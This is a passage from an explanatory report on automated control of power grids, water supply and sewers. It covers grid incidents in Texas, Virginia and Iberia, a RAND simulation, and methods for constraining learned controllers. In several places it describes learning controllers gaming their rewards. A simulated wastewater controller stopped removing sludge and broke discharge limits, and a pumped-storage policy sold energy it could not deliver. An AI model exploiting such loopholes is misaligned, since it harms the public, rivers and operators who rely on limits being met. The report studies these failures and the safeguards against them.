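ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to disconnect up to 20,000 megawatts of demand at a time. This protected the frequency, and the grid survived. But some of the circuits the utilities switched off supplied wells, compressors and processing plants that sent gas to power stations. Most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. Freezing directly caused more of the fall in gas production than loss of power did, but the inquiry attributed about a fifth of the fall to loss of power, including outages from storm damage to lines.

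Disconnections that reduce the fuel supply to power plants also reduce generation, which offsets part of the relief they provide. Suppose, hypothetically, that every 100 megawatts of disconnections removes the gas for 20 megawatts of generation. A shortage of 1,000 megawatts then requires disconnecting 1,000 + 200 + 40 and so on, which adds up to 1,250 megawatts. The utilities' switching equipment worked as intended, but the lists it relied on left out a connection between the gas and electricity networks.

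More than 4.5 million people lost power. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but they set aside circuits with hospitals and circuits reserved for automatic load shedding, which left too few to rotate. Some households went without electricity for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold.

According to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, the inquiry led to two cold-weather standards that FERC approved in February 2024. The emergency operations standard requires grid operators to identify critical gas facilities when they plan disconnections.

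### Who gets disconnected

RAND warned that a program might divert energy from older, inefficient homes, but did not report this happening. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) lists "unethical or illegal decision-making by the model" among possible risks.

Disconnections can be unequal without any such program, as they were in Texas. Carvallo and colleagues compared satellite images of the state at night before and during the 2021 blackout. Neighbourhoods with large minority populations were about four times as likely to be dark as predominantly white ones. The images don't show insulation or whether an outage was a deliberate disconnection or a broken line, so the comparison isn't a direct test of RAND's suggestion. One possible explanation is that utilities disconnect whole circuits but spare those that serve hospitals, and the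 households on the spared circuits are not a random sample of the population.

An optimiser might disconnect inefficient homes first, depending on what it is set to minimise. If it minimises unserved energy and values each unit equally, insulation makes no difference. But utilities often report reliability as the number of customers interrupted, and a program could easily be built to minimise that number instead. Suppose an old house with electric heating uses 8 kilowatts on a freezing night and a new one uses 4. Saving 50 megawatts means disconnecting 6,250 old houses or 12,500 new ones. A program that minimises the number of customers interrupted would disconnect the old houses, which also become dangerously cold sooner.

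RAND's suggestion is therefore plausible under one common measure of performance, though there seems to be no documented case. An engineer can check for the problem before deployment by running the program on past shortages and comparing the homes it disconnects with those it leaves connected.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

Utilities chose which customers to disconnect in Texas, but data centres in northern Virginia disconnected themselves. The area has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and their power supplies switch to batteries or generators when the grid voltage drops.

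At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Other equipment then reconnected it to see whether the fault had cleared. This routine, called automatic reclosing, restores a line quickly after a brief fault, such as a lightning strike. Because this fault was permanent, reconnecting the line caused more short circuits. Each end of the line was reconnected three times, once at the same moment as the other end, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the first. Each lowered the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

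Many data centres can ride through one such dip on batteries and return to the grid almost at once. However, some are also set to switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid together and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

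The relays protected the line, reclosing was meant to restore it, and the counting rule protected the computers. Each worked as designed, but together they left the rest of the grid with a sudden surplus of generation, which pushed the frequency to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 per cent above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it, and nobody lost power as a result of the event.

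The timing of the dips suggests a simple fix. If the line's equipment had waited 45 seconds longer before the third dip and delayed its later attempts by the same amount, no three dips would have fallen within a minute and the typical rule would not have triggered. NERC recommends that utilities consider data centres when they configure reclosing, but a utility can do this only if it knows the settings inside its customers' buildings.

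### A larger repeat and the regulators' response

A similar event removed about 1,500 megawatts of load in February 2025. The largest happened on 22 July 2026, when a poorly tightened connection overheated and a conductor pulled free. According to PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, protection systems first disconnected 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load. Losing so much load raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage triggered protection that disconnected another 1,099 megawatts.

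According to control-room figures in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), PJM's area control error went from −246 to 3,928 megawatts within about a minute. Roughly three-quarters of the change came from exports, which rose by about 3,200 megawatts as the surplus flowed to neighbouring grids. The rise in frequency, which peaked at 60.092 hertz, explains most of the rest if scheduled exports stayed the same. PJM told power plants to reduce output and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30.

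NERC issued an advisory alert in September 2025. It later found that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre load it evaluated would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. NERC's stronger alert of May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, set out seven actions, including modelling computers separately from cooling equipment, testing new sites at 10 per cent above and below normal voltage where possible, and installing fault recorders. Utilities had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

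Six days before the July event, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December for binding standards. NERC filed its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first standards will not specify how deep a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate, a requirement PJM expects in 2027. In the meantime, PJM has proposed its own rules (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*), and ERCOT is introducing mandatory ones (Bell, 2026, *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*).

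The national standards may also not cover smaller sites. The May alert mentioned a draft threshold of 20 megawatts, but the version that passed a ballot in October covers only sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Walton (2026), *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. Fifty 40-megawatt sites with the same factory settings could still disconnect at the same time, removing 2,000 megawatts of demand from the grid.

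The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that guidance should reflect the limits of the equipment and not single out one industry. The argument about equipment limits is reasonable for cooling motors, which can't run at a quarter of their normal voltage, but weaker for the rule that counts dips, because somebody chose the limit of three.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The second wave in Virginia stopped after a minute. In Spain, a similar chain reaction among generators continued until all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

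It involved reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to lower the voltage. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises at nearby generators.

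ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of European transmission operators, sets out the sequence on 28 April 2025. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate between Spain and the rest of Europe. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with agreed measures, which also lightened the load on the lines and so raised the voltage. Then generators began to disconnect:

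| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses totalled about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand in total, so the initial losses were about 8 per cent of that. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

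Each generator's overvoltage protection was there to protect its own equipment, and some generators were set to disconnect earlier than the rules required. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the normal range and the level at which generators disconnect.

The last automatic defence was load shedding, designed for a shortage of generation. It operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers supports the frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The collapse harmed people far from any of these devices. In Galicia, according to press reports, three members of a family died of carbon monoxide poisoning after apparently using a generator to run a breathing machine.

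The expert panel named no single cause. Many solar and wind plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on their output, not on the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts absorbs only 10 when it cuts production to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage is already too high. Conventional plants were required to control voltage, but some did not fully do so, and the rules set no financial consequence for this.

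Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy (2025) said that the law at the time did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control. ENTSO-E's president blamed the blackout on voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Both claims fit the panel's findings, but the two causes are hard to separate because the plants' fixed settings were part of how Spain controlled voltage.

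### Blackouts that automation prevents

More automation might have prevented the blackout in Spain. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand and had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. Automatic switching could have acted within seconds, though the panel's presentation does not establish that the remaining reactors would have been enough.

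Automatic devices also kept the blackout from spreading. Two seconds after Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, the lines to France disconnected, and the rest of the continent was undisturbed apart from a small area of southern France. In Virginia in July 2026, relays switched off capacitor banks when the voltage rose too high, and operators took the remaining steps. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that large loads can drop or oscillate within seconds, which leaves little or no time for people to respond. For disturbances that fast, the realistic way to deal with a badly set automatic device is to improve its settings rather than rely on operators.

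AI may also help prevent shortages. In RAND's model of a cold European week, software that moved electricity use to cheaper hours had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. However, Van Soest and colleagues found that combining several AI applications would not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

It is hard to compare the blackouts that automation causes with those it prevents, because investigators study blackouts but not the thousands of short circuits that relays clear without consequence.

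### RAND's game of generators and customers

None of the controllers in these three events used machine learning. RAND used its simulation to explore what happens when some controllers do. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) adapted a model that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The model's two types of player are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers and decide how much to consume.

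generator's payoff = −cost of production − λ × |imbalance|
aggregator's payoff = benefit from consumption − λ × |imbalance|

The imbalance is the gap between total production and total consumption, including losses, and λ is large enough that every player has a reason to close it. The researchers measure the grid's performance as total benefits minus total costs and the imbalance penalty, which they count once. If one player changes its plan, the grid's performance therefore changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff.

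In each turn, the program picks one player at random to revise its plan. Some players lose their communications and have to keep their old plan. The others choose by chance, with better actions more likely:

probability of an action = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ the sum of exp(T × payoff) over all actions considered

If T is 3 and one action is better than another by one unit, the player is about 20 times as likely to choose the better one, so poor choices are rare but possible.

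An "AI-enabled" player has one of four advantages over the others. It can consider every possible action instead of only small changes to its current plan, it gets more turns, it is half as likely to lose communications, or it has a higher T and so chooses the best action more reliably. Tapia and colleagues tested each advantage separately. They varied the number of AI-enabled players of each type from one to about a dozen and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each combination.

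Problems arose only when the controllers had the wider choice of actions. With three AI-enabled generators and three AI-enabled aggregators, the grid quickly came close to its best possible score, near zero, and stayed there. With six, ten or twelve of each, more and more of the runs fell to a stable state with a score of about −4.5 million, and none of those runs recovered.

This is probably because a player with every action available occasionally makes a very large mistake. The next player may be of the wrong type to correct it, may be limited to small changes, or may make a mistake too. Players restricted to small changes can make only small mistakes. The restriction works much like a ramp-rate limit, but when all the players had it, the score settled at about −970,000, much worse than the average of roughly −16,000 with three AI-enabled players of each type. In this model, scores were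 better with a few unrestricted players than with none or many.

The result is weak evidence about real AI. The "AI" players don't learn. They follow the rule that Wang and colleagues gave to all players, and RAND created the "human" players by restricting that rule. A person with authority to make large changes would have the same effect as an "AI" player. A capable AI system would presumably have both a full range of actions and a higher T, but the main tests don't show whether players with both would avoid the large mistakes.

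A more basic doubt is whether the good state is real. Tapia and colleagues could not reproduce the original results exactly. Like Wang and colleagues, they found the stable state at −4.5 million, but the good state near zero appeared only in Tapia and colleagues' version. If it results from their starting conditions or parameters, the decline they attribute to AI may be an artefact too.

The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and its total score doesn't show who loses. It also can't represent what happened in Virginia, where data centres protected themselves in a way that harmed the grid, because no player can gain by making the total score worse. RAND published the study as a working paper, and Tapia and colleagues present their findings as suggestions for further research. Their advice to limit how much an AI system can change at once is sensible, but the simulation supports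 it less well than the July 2026 event, in which conventional devices dropped thousands of megawatts in about a minute.

### Automated trading

Newer evidence about controllers acting on each other comes mainly from incidents. In a review published in January, NERC (2026) found that cryptocurrency mines had reduced their load during faults that relays cleared normally, much as data centres had. Experiments with several learned controllers on a realistic grid would be more informative about AI, but there are few published results from working grids.

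In November 2026, FERC's enforcement staff issued their first guidance on AI in electricity trading, where programs respond to each other through prices. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains that a company remains responsible for market manipulation even if an AI system directed the trades. The staff recommend testing AI-generated strategies against historical market data and auditing them regularly.

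Testing a trading program on historical data can reveal a strategy that would have manipulated last year's market. It is less useful for predicting how competitors' programs will react, because the recorded prices don't change in response to the program being tested. Two companies' programs could each pass this test and still, when trading against each other, make power plants raise and lower their output in ways neither company intended.

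## Drinking water and sewers: saving energy and moving the overflow

Water companies also buy power at prices that change through the day, and storage tanks let them choose when to pump. Automatic control saves money this way in water supply and wastewater treatment, and in sewers it reduces spills during storms. The harms it doesn't account for can affect households at the end of a pipe, rivers, the climate, and people who live or swim near outfalls, where overfull sewers spill.

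### Pumping when power is cheap

Suppose a town uses a steady 100 cubic metres of water an hour. Its pump can deliver up to 300 cubic metres an hour and uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Power costs $50 a megawatt-hour for eight hours at night and $150 for the other sixteen. Pumping 100 cubic metres an hour around the clock costs $112 a day. Pumping 300 an hour at night and nothing by day costs $48. The tank then gains 1,600 cubic metres overnight and loses them by the next evening.

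If the tank has a floor area of 400 square metres, its level falls by 4 metres during the day. Each metre of water adds about 0.1 bar of pressure, so the town has 0.4 bar less in the evening than in the morning, and residents on high ground notice first. At night, the faster flow raises the pressure near the pump and pushes more water out through leaks. It also increases friction in the pipes, so the real saving would be less than $64.

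The schedule also affects water age, the time since the water left the treatment plant. Suppose the tank always keeps 800 cubic metres in reserve for fires and pump failures, and new water mixes completely with old. The water leaving the tank is then on average 16 hours old in the morning and 32 hours old by the end of the day. Chlorine, which keeps bacteria from growing in the pipes, breaks down as the water ages. If the water enters the tank with 0.65 milligrams of chlorine a litre and loses 5 per cent of that chlorine each hour, compounding, it leaves with 0.40 in the morning and 0.18 in the evening. The World Health Organization recommends at least 0.2 where the water reaches the customer.

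Raising the chlorine to 0.73 milligrams a litre would fix the evening shortfall. But people who receive fresh water at night would get the higher dose too, and chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products. Regulators limit some of these because of a possible cancer risk. Halving the reserve would also keep the chlorine just above 0.2, but it would leave the town only four hours of water if the pump failed at the end of the day.

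Moving less water through the tank can make the stored water older. If the pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour at night and 50 by day, the tank gains and loses only 800 cubic metres each day, and its oldest water averages 44 hours old. A utility therefore needs a minimum daily turnover for each tank, as well as limits on its level, pressure at vulnerable points and chlorine.

Research models often include only some of these limits. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) minimises electricity cost within limits on pump flow and tank level. The pumping problem in Salaorni and colleagues' benchmark rewards a controller for meeting demand and avoiding overflow. *Benchmarking the Performance of Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Agents* (Welham, 2023) gives a full score of 100 whenever a simulated tank is exactly half full, however old the water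 is. A real utility can allow for water age when it chooses the level limits, but the controller would not detect an error in those limits. Researchers have also begun to train controllers for the chlorine itself. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), for example, evolves neural networks in simulation to meet several goals at once.

### Treatment plants that save on air and sludge

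Controllers in drinking water treatment, such as K-water's, mostly adjust chemical doses, while those at wastewater plants mainly adjust the air supply. Bacteria need oxygen to turn ammonium, which is toxic to fish, into nitrate. When the air is off, other bacteria turn the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas. Blowing air through the tanks uses about half of a typical plant's electricity, so it is the obvious place to save energy.

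Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, trained controllers on a standard simulated wastewater plant. The controllers were rewarded for lowering the total of the plant's operating cost and a charge for the pollution it discharged. A controller that set only the oxygen level saved 1.8 per cent compared with the plant's normal operation. One that controlled seven actions saved 8.1 per cent and kept the discharge within its limits.

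The researchers then let a controller also decide how much sludge to remove. Sludge is the surplus mass of bacteria that grows as the plant works, and disposing of it was the largest operating cost. The controller almost stopped removing it and incurred the pollution charge instead. The saving rose to 11.5 per cent, but the discharged water broke the limits. This is the same kind of loophole as the $20 river penalty in the reservoir example, but here a learning program found it without anyone pointing it out. Croll and colleagues suggest that the simulator's cost formula undervalued pollution. The seven-action controller's reward undervalued it just as much, but that controller stayed within the limits because it had no control over the sludge.

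*Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) describes a similar tendency in a simulated plant that had to cover its own energy costs. Each time the quality limits were relaxed, the controller ran the plant more cheaply.

Discharge limits don't cover everything a plant emits. The bacteria that remove nitrogen also release nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 265 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century. Stentoft, Munk-Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritize effluent quality, operational costs or global warming*, simulated a small Danish plant at Nørre Snede using its own data. They gave one controller four different objectives in turn and compared the results with the plant's existing rules. On the example day, 14 January 2019, the nitrous oxide emissions were:

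| What the controller minimised | Nitrous oxide (kg of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | 282 |
| Electricity cost plus the tax on discharged nitrogen | 228 |
| Nitrogen in the discharged water | 69 |
| Total warming effect | 65 |
| Nothing: existing rules | 220 |

All four plans met the discharge limits. To save electricity, the controller let ammonium rise almost to its limit of 1.5 milligrams a litre, and in the model the bacteria then gave off more nitrous oxide as they broke it down. The plan that minimised electricity use had a higher bill than the plan that minimised cost, 279 kroner against 248, because power prices were negative before dawn and the cheapest plan ran the blowers hard then.

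Avoiding the harm would have cost little. Stentoft and colleagues also tried objectives that combined cost and warming. With 65 per cent of the weight on warming, the plant emitted 125 kilograms less a day for about 50 kroner more than the cheapest plan. Any weight between 20 and 75 per cent beat the existing rules on both cost and warming. A strict limit could partly replace a better objective. When the researchers set the ammonium limit below 0.8 milligrams a litre, all four objectives led to similar operation.

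These emissions are estimates, because the model calculates nitrous oxide from how fast bacteria remove ammonium. Measurements at working plants show how uncertain such estimates can be. Chen and Sin, in *Quantification and Analyses of N2O Emission*, report a year of data from Avedøre, a large plant near Copenhagen, with sensors in two of its four reactors. In one reactor, the monthly share of incoming nitrogen that escaped as nitrous oxide ranged from 0.01 to 3.55 per cent. The yearly figure of 1.05 per cent was 30 times the standard value that international guidelines had suggested. The other reactor followed the same seasonal pattern but emitted notably different amounts.

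A sensor in one tank may therefore be a poor guide to emissions from the whole plant. *Enhancing the interpretability of spatially variable N2O model predictions with soft sensors* (Raeisi Gahrouei, Ramin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between emissions from the first tank and those from the next two at the Dutch plant Kralingseveer. A controller rewarded for lowering one sensor's reading could leave emissions elsewhere unchanged or increase them.

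But using less air doesn't always increase emissions. *Emissions, Energy, and Performance* (Gutenberger, Downing and colleagues, 2025) reports a full-scale trial at Green Bay, Wisconsin, that lowered the oxygen in one basin and left a parallel basin unchanged. The test basin needed 22 to 30 per cent less air. Nitrous oxide rose when the oxygen first fell to 0.5 milligrams a litre, then returned to about its earlier level as the bacteria adapted. This is better evidence than a simulation, but only the test basin had nitrous oxide sensors, and a probe failed in August, before any winter data were collected. Some of the researchers also work for the company that supplied the control method.

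Operators who measure a plant's nitrous oxide emissions can make reducing them one of the goals of aeration control. *Dynamically predicting nitrous oxide emissions* (2025) reports that a decision-support tool helped choose aeration settings at an industrial plant and cut the share of nitrogen lost as nitrous oxide from 1.4 to 0.4 per cent. *Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, a page by the consultancy Isle Utilities, describes software at a French plant that updates the aeration setpoints every minute and lets the operator choose whether to prioritise lower costs or lower nitrous oxide emissions.

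### Two outfalls and one storage basin

Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. In a storm, the pipes can fill up and spill the mixture into rivers or the sea. A controller reduces the spills by using gates and pumps to send water to parts of the network that still have room. It usually uses measurements of water levels, flows and rainfall, and is often designed to minimize the total volume spilled.

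In this invented example, a city has an outfall on a canal and another beside a bathing beach. A storm would spill 6,000 cubic metres at each. A 5,000-cubic-metre storage basin can take water from either side. Water from the canal side arrives slowly, so the treatment plant can partly empty the basin during the storm, and each cubic metre of space prevents 1.2 cubic metres of spill. Water from the beach side comes in a short burst, so each cubic metre of space prevents only one.

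| Use of the basin | Canal spill (m³) | Beach spill (m³) | Total (m³) | Total with beach counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half for each side | 3,000 | 3,500 | 6,500 | 13,500 |
| All for the canal side | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| All for the beach side | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |

Suppose the city has divided the basin equally and then installs a controller that minimises the total spill. The controller gives all the space to the canal side, which reduces the total by 8 per cent but increases the spill at the beach by 71 per cent. An annual report that gave only the total would show an improvement.

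Counting each cubic metre at the beach three times reverses the decision. So does any weight above 1.2, but a weight of 1.1 changes nothing, so a city that raises the weight in small steps might see no effect and then a sudden switch. If the canal runs through a poor district, the switch harms its residents, who now get the entire 6,000 cubic metres. Their claim might deserve a higher weight than the swimmers', particularly in winter when nobody is at the beach, but the city can't decide that by measuring the water.

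Another approach is to penalise inequality. *Fair-MPC* (2023), a general method that isn't specific to sewers, adds a penalty that grows with the square of each group's distance from the average result. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, each outfall in the example would spill about 3,270 cubic metres, for a total of 6,545. Equal volumes don't necessarily do equal harm, since people swim at one place and perhaps not at the other. Volume is also a poor measure of how dirty the water is. *A review of pollution-based real-time modelling and control for sewage systems* describes a learned controller, tested in simulation, that uses the concentration of suspended solids among its inputs and is designed to reduce both flooding and pollution.

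Copenhagen's engineers have worked for years on how to weight outfalls, partly because overflows there can close beaches and harbour baths, as Klimatilpasning.dk's *Radar ensures overflow of sewers is avoided* explains. *Water quality based real time control of integrated urban drainage* simulated a year in the city's Lynetten catchment with a method that ranks outfalls by sensitivity. In the simulation, adding water quality to the control goals reduced pollution at an outfall near bathing waters, mainly in medium-sized overflows. Storage space probably matters most in medium-sized storms, since the sewers can cope with small ones and very large ones fill every basin.

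### South Bend's sewers in operation

South Bend, Indiana, has one of the best-known automated sewer systems in daily use. The International Water Association (IWA) reports that the city, with just over 100,000 people, used to spill 1 to 2 billion gallons (4 to 8 million cubic metres) a year. In 2011 it agreed to a legally binding plan to reduce the spills, estimated to cost more than $860 million. It also installed sensors and software that trade spare pipe capacity as if in a market, so that a pipe close to overflowing can use room in an emptier one. UNITRACC's *Smart Sewer Technology Satisfies EPA Consent Decree, Saves City $400 Million*, a reposted company release, describes more than 165 sensors and software agents managing 13 automated gates and valves, which operators can override.

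According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), overflow volume has fallen by more than 70 per cent, or roughly 1 billion gallons a year, and the sewers no longer spill in dry weather. *South Bend, Indiana reduces combined sewer overflow 80 percent, saves $400 million*, a page from the supplier, Xylem, reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent but gives the same 1 billion gallons. It also reports that the average concentration in the St. Joseph River of *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates sewage, has fallen by more than half.

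Drier years alone are unlikely to explain a reduction this large, but the published totals don't separate the software's effect from that of any construction in the same period. EPA's estimate of $500 million in savings depends on comparison with a plan the city didn't carry out in full. The totals also don't show what happened at each outfall. Most outfalls probably benefit when the overall volume falls by 70 per cent, but one could still have become worse. A yearly table of spills by outfall would show whether any did, and the city's sensors may already collect much of the data.

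### A language model with a fallback

In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to control seven sewer pumps in a simulation of a city in eastern China. One program collects official rainstorm warnings, and another combines them with sensor readings and written operating advice to decide which pumps to run. A final check tests whether the action follows the written rules and is timed appropriately. If the action fails this check, the system uses a validated standard strategy instead.

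In ten storms based on rainfall records from 2015 and 2016, the system cut the combined volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69 to 91 per cent compared with the existing rules, which start a pump when its tank reaches a set level. A conventional optimiser cut it by 79 to 95 per cent, but the researchers gave it complete knowledge of the network and unlimited computing time, which no real city has.

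Tian and colleagues attribute much of the gain to starting the pumps before the rain arrives. A fixed rule that started them whenever the weather service issued a warning might therefore achieve much of the same gain without a language model. Comparing the models with that rule would be more informative than comparing them with rules that ignore the forecast. Rewording the models' instructions without changing their meaning also changed the results, by about 5 per cent for the steadiest of the four models tested.

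The reported reductions are totals for the whole network, as in South Bend. The fallback protects against actions that break the written rules, so it would protect a particular beach or district only if one of those rules covered that place.

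## Controllers that learn, and how limits are imposed on them

The language-model system for sewer pumps switched to a standard strategy whenever a proposed action broke a written rule. Controllers that learn by trial and error need similar limits, because their designers choose the reward and the simulator but not the policy the controllers learn.

### What training puts into a policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. The trained policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions using numbers, called weights, that training sets. The spillway rule at the invented reservoir has three numbers, and an engineer can explain what each one does. In *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient*, Bo, Huang and Lu (2026) train a policy for two reservoirs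 with three layers of 128 units, or about 34,000 weights. Engineers can test such a network in as many situations as they can simulate, but they can't work out why it opens a gate by reading the weights.

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well in the simulator. At the simulated wastewater plant described earlier, that meant removing hardly any sludge. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a less obvious loophole. Its simulated plant, a pumped-storage plant like Taum Sauk, sells power a day ahead and settles any difference at the price on the day. The machine can't run at very low output, so the plant can sell a small amount of energy for an hour in which it can't deliver any. If it sells 10 megawatt-hours at $60 each and the price on the day is $50, it receives $600, buys the missing energy back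 for $500, and makes $100 without delivering anything. The two prices are about equal on average, so the market does little to discourage such sales.

A policy may also act badly in conditions it wasn't trained on. Suppose a policy for the invented reservoir trains only on inflows between 40 and 100 cubic metres a second. The rules "release the inflow" and "release the inflow, but never more than 110" would then score the same in training. If a storm brings 200, the dam releases all of it under the first rule. Under the second, it holds back 90, and the reservoir rises by 16 centimetres an hour. Designers can't tell from the training data which of these rules, if either, the network has learned. Sensor faults also produce unfamiliar inputs unless the designers simulate them in training.

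Waddington (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation of a Cascade River System*, measured a decline of this kind in an advisory tool for New Zealand's Waikato River. One version ran for an average of 6,536 minutes before breaching a limit in the two years of data used to select it, but 4,560 minutes in the next two years. Part of the drop is probably a selection effect, because the best score among many versions tends to be partly luck.

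### Model predictive control

Model predictive control uses an explicit model instead of a learned policy. At every step, the controller measures the system, finds the best sequence of actions for the next few minutes or hours, and carries out only the first action.

Suppose the inflow to the invented reservoir is 60 cubic metres a second and is forecast to rise to 120 for six hours, starting six hours from now. The river's flow must stay at or below 90, and the reservoir may rise by 20 centimetres, which leaves room for 400,000 cubic metres. Releasing 90 throughout the storm would still add 648,000 cubic metres to the reservoir, so the controller must release an extra 248,000 beforehand. The steadiest way is to release 71.5 a second for the six hours before the storm. An hour later, a new forecast lowers the storm's inflow to 110. The storm would now add 432,000 cubic metres, and the hour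 of extra release has increased the room to 441,000, so the controller returns the release to 60.

Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, use model predictive control as a benchmark for a pumped-storage unit that must draw an agreed average power in each five-minute block. Every second, it minimises

[15 × (running power error)² + 1.5 × wear index], added up over the next 45 seconds,
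+ 3,500 × (predicted error in the five-minute average)²

The gate opening ranges from 0 to 1 and may change by at most 0.004 per second, and the rotor speed must stay between 45 and 55 hertz. An engineer can read all of these limits and add another in an afternoon.

This approach can take too long to compute, rely on an inaccurate model, or neglect what happens after the plan ends. Waddington reports that Mercury, the company that runs the Waikato dams, tried a related planning program in the late 1990s. The program kept within the operating limits, but its plans often ended with every lake empty, and it was too slow to keep up with changes on the river. A learned policy does most of its computing during training and can then respond almost at once.

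### Penalties and limits on averages

Engineers have five main ways to impose limits on a learned policy. The weakest is a penalty in the reward, which doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit, as the $20 river penalty at the invented reservoir showed. Park and colleagues charged one version of their controller $50 for every megawatt that it committed but could not deliver in a five-minute step. That version still incurred a median of 74 such charges a day, equivalent to about 6 megawatt-hours. The charges come to $3,700 a day, close to the $4,270 that this version earned on average, so the extra revenue alone probably doesn't explain the breaches. Imperfect training is likely to have contributed, since some training runs produced many breaches and others none.

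Constrained training adjusts the penalty automatically. In its Lagrangian form, the program maximises

average reward − λ × (average breach − allowed breach)

and after each round of training it updates the penalty rate λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (average breach − allowed breach))

The penalty rate rises while the policy breaches the limit too much and falls when the policy has margin left. This procedure would raise the river penalty from $20 to about $28, where flooding the gravel bank is no longer profitable.

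The limit then holds on average, under conditions like those in training. λ is fixed after training, so it doesn't adjust if electricity prices later rise. Because the limit is an average, an allowance of one flooded hour a month also permits twelve flooded hours in a row once a year. Kwon and colleagues likewise object that constrained training improves compliance on average but doesn't guarantee it in the worst case.

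Averages can hide long outages on power grids too. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, calculated hourly plans for gas plants that back up offshore wind, using exact optimisation instead of a learned policy. They included the number of consecutive hours of shortage in the system's state so that they could forbid a second hour in a row. In simulations covering 17 years, this rule reduced unmet demand by 42 per cent and raised costs by 1.4 per cent. A cap on the yearly average achieved almost the same reduction and raised costs by 0.1 per cent, but it did not limit how long an outage could last. No control method could have prevented every shortage with the model's 13 gas plants, because that would have required a fourteenth.

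### Masks and projection

A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If the pumped-storage plant can currently pump at 60 to 100 megawatts, stand idle or generate at 40 to 100, the mask maps every possible output of the network onto one of those options. Park and colleagues used a similar restriction to prevent their trading program from offering to sell at a lower price than it offered to buy. An earlier version typically did this, so in 28 per cent of the intervals in which it had a choice, both orders went through and cancelled out.

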